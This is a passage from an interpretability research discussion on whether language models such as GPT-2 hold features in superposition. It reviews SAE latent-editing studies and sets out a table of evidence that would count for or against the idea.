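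Miller and colleagues came closest to making isolated edits, in their work on nearly perpendicular directions in a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE had 65,536 latents for 2,304 dimensions, and they compared four strengths of the penalty on overlap, including zero. They swapped latents that represent first names and checked on 3,960 examples whether the model used the new name and still reasoned correctly. They edited only 12 latents, all for names, which is far too few to test whether more than 2,304 can be edited in isolation.

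Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 report that gives every token in a model's vocabulary a vector, based on how activations affect the chance of producing that token. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. In one task, swapping the vectors for two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time, but successful swaps of individual concepts don't show that all the vectors have separable effects.

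### Results for and against superposition

Each of the three measurements could come out either way:

| Measurement | Supports superposition | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint recovery | One readout recovers several thousand weakly correlated features from GPT-2, but far fewer from a random copy | The number of recovered features levels off below 768 as the list grows, although the same method recovers thousands from realistic synthetic data |
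| Interference | Reading errors have the sign and size that the overlaps predict, even under the best linear readout | A linear readout stays accurate however many of the features occur together |
| Separable effects | More than 768 features respond as intended, alone and in small sets | Beyond some number below 768, every new edit has the same effect as a combination of earlier ones |

The measurements might also disagree. If a readout recovered 3,000 features but only 300 had separable effects, the layer would contain many properties that later layers don't use individually, much like the ANDs in a random network. That would be superposition in the sense of recoverable information, but it would not show that GPT-2 computes with more features than it has dimensions.
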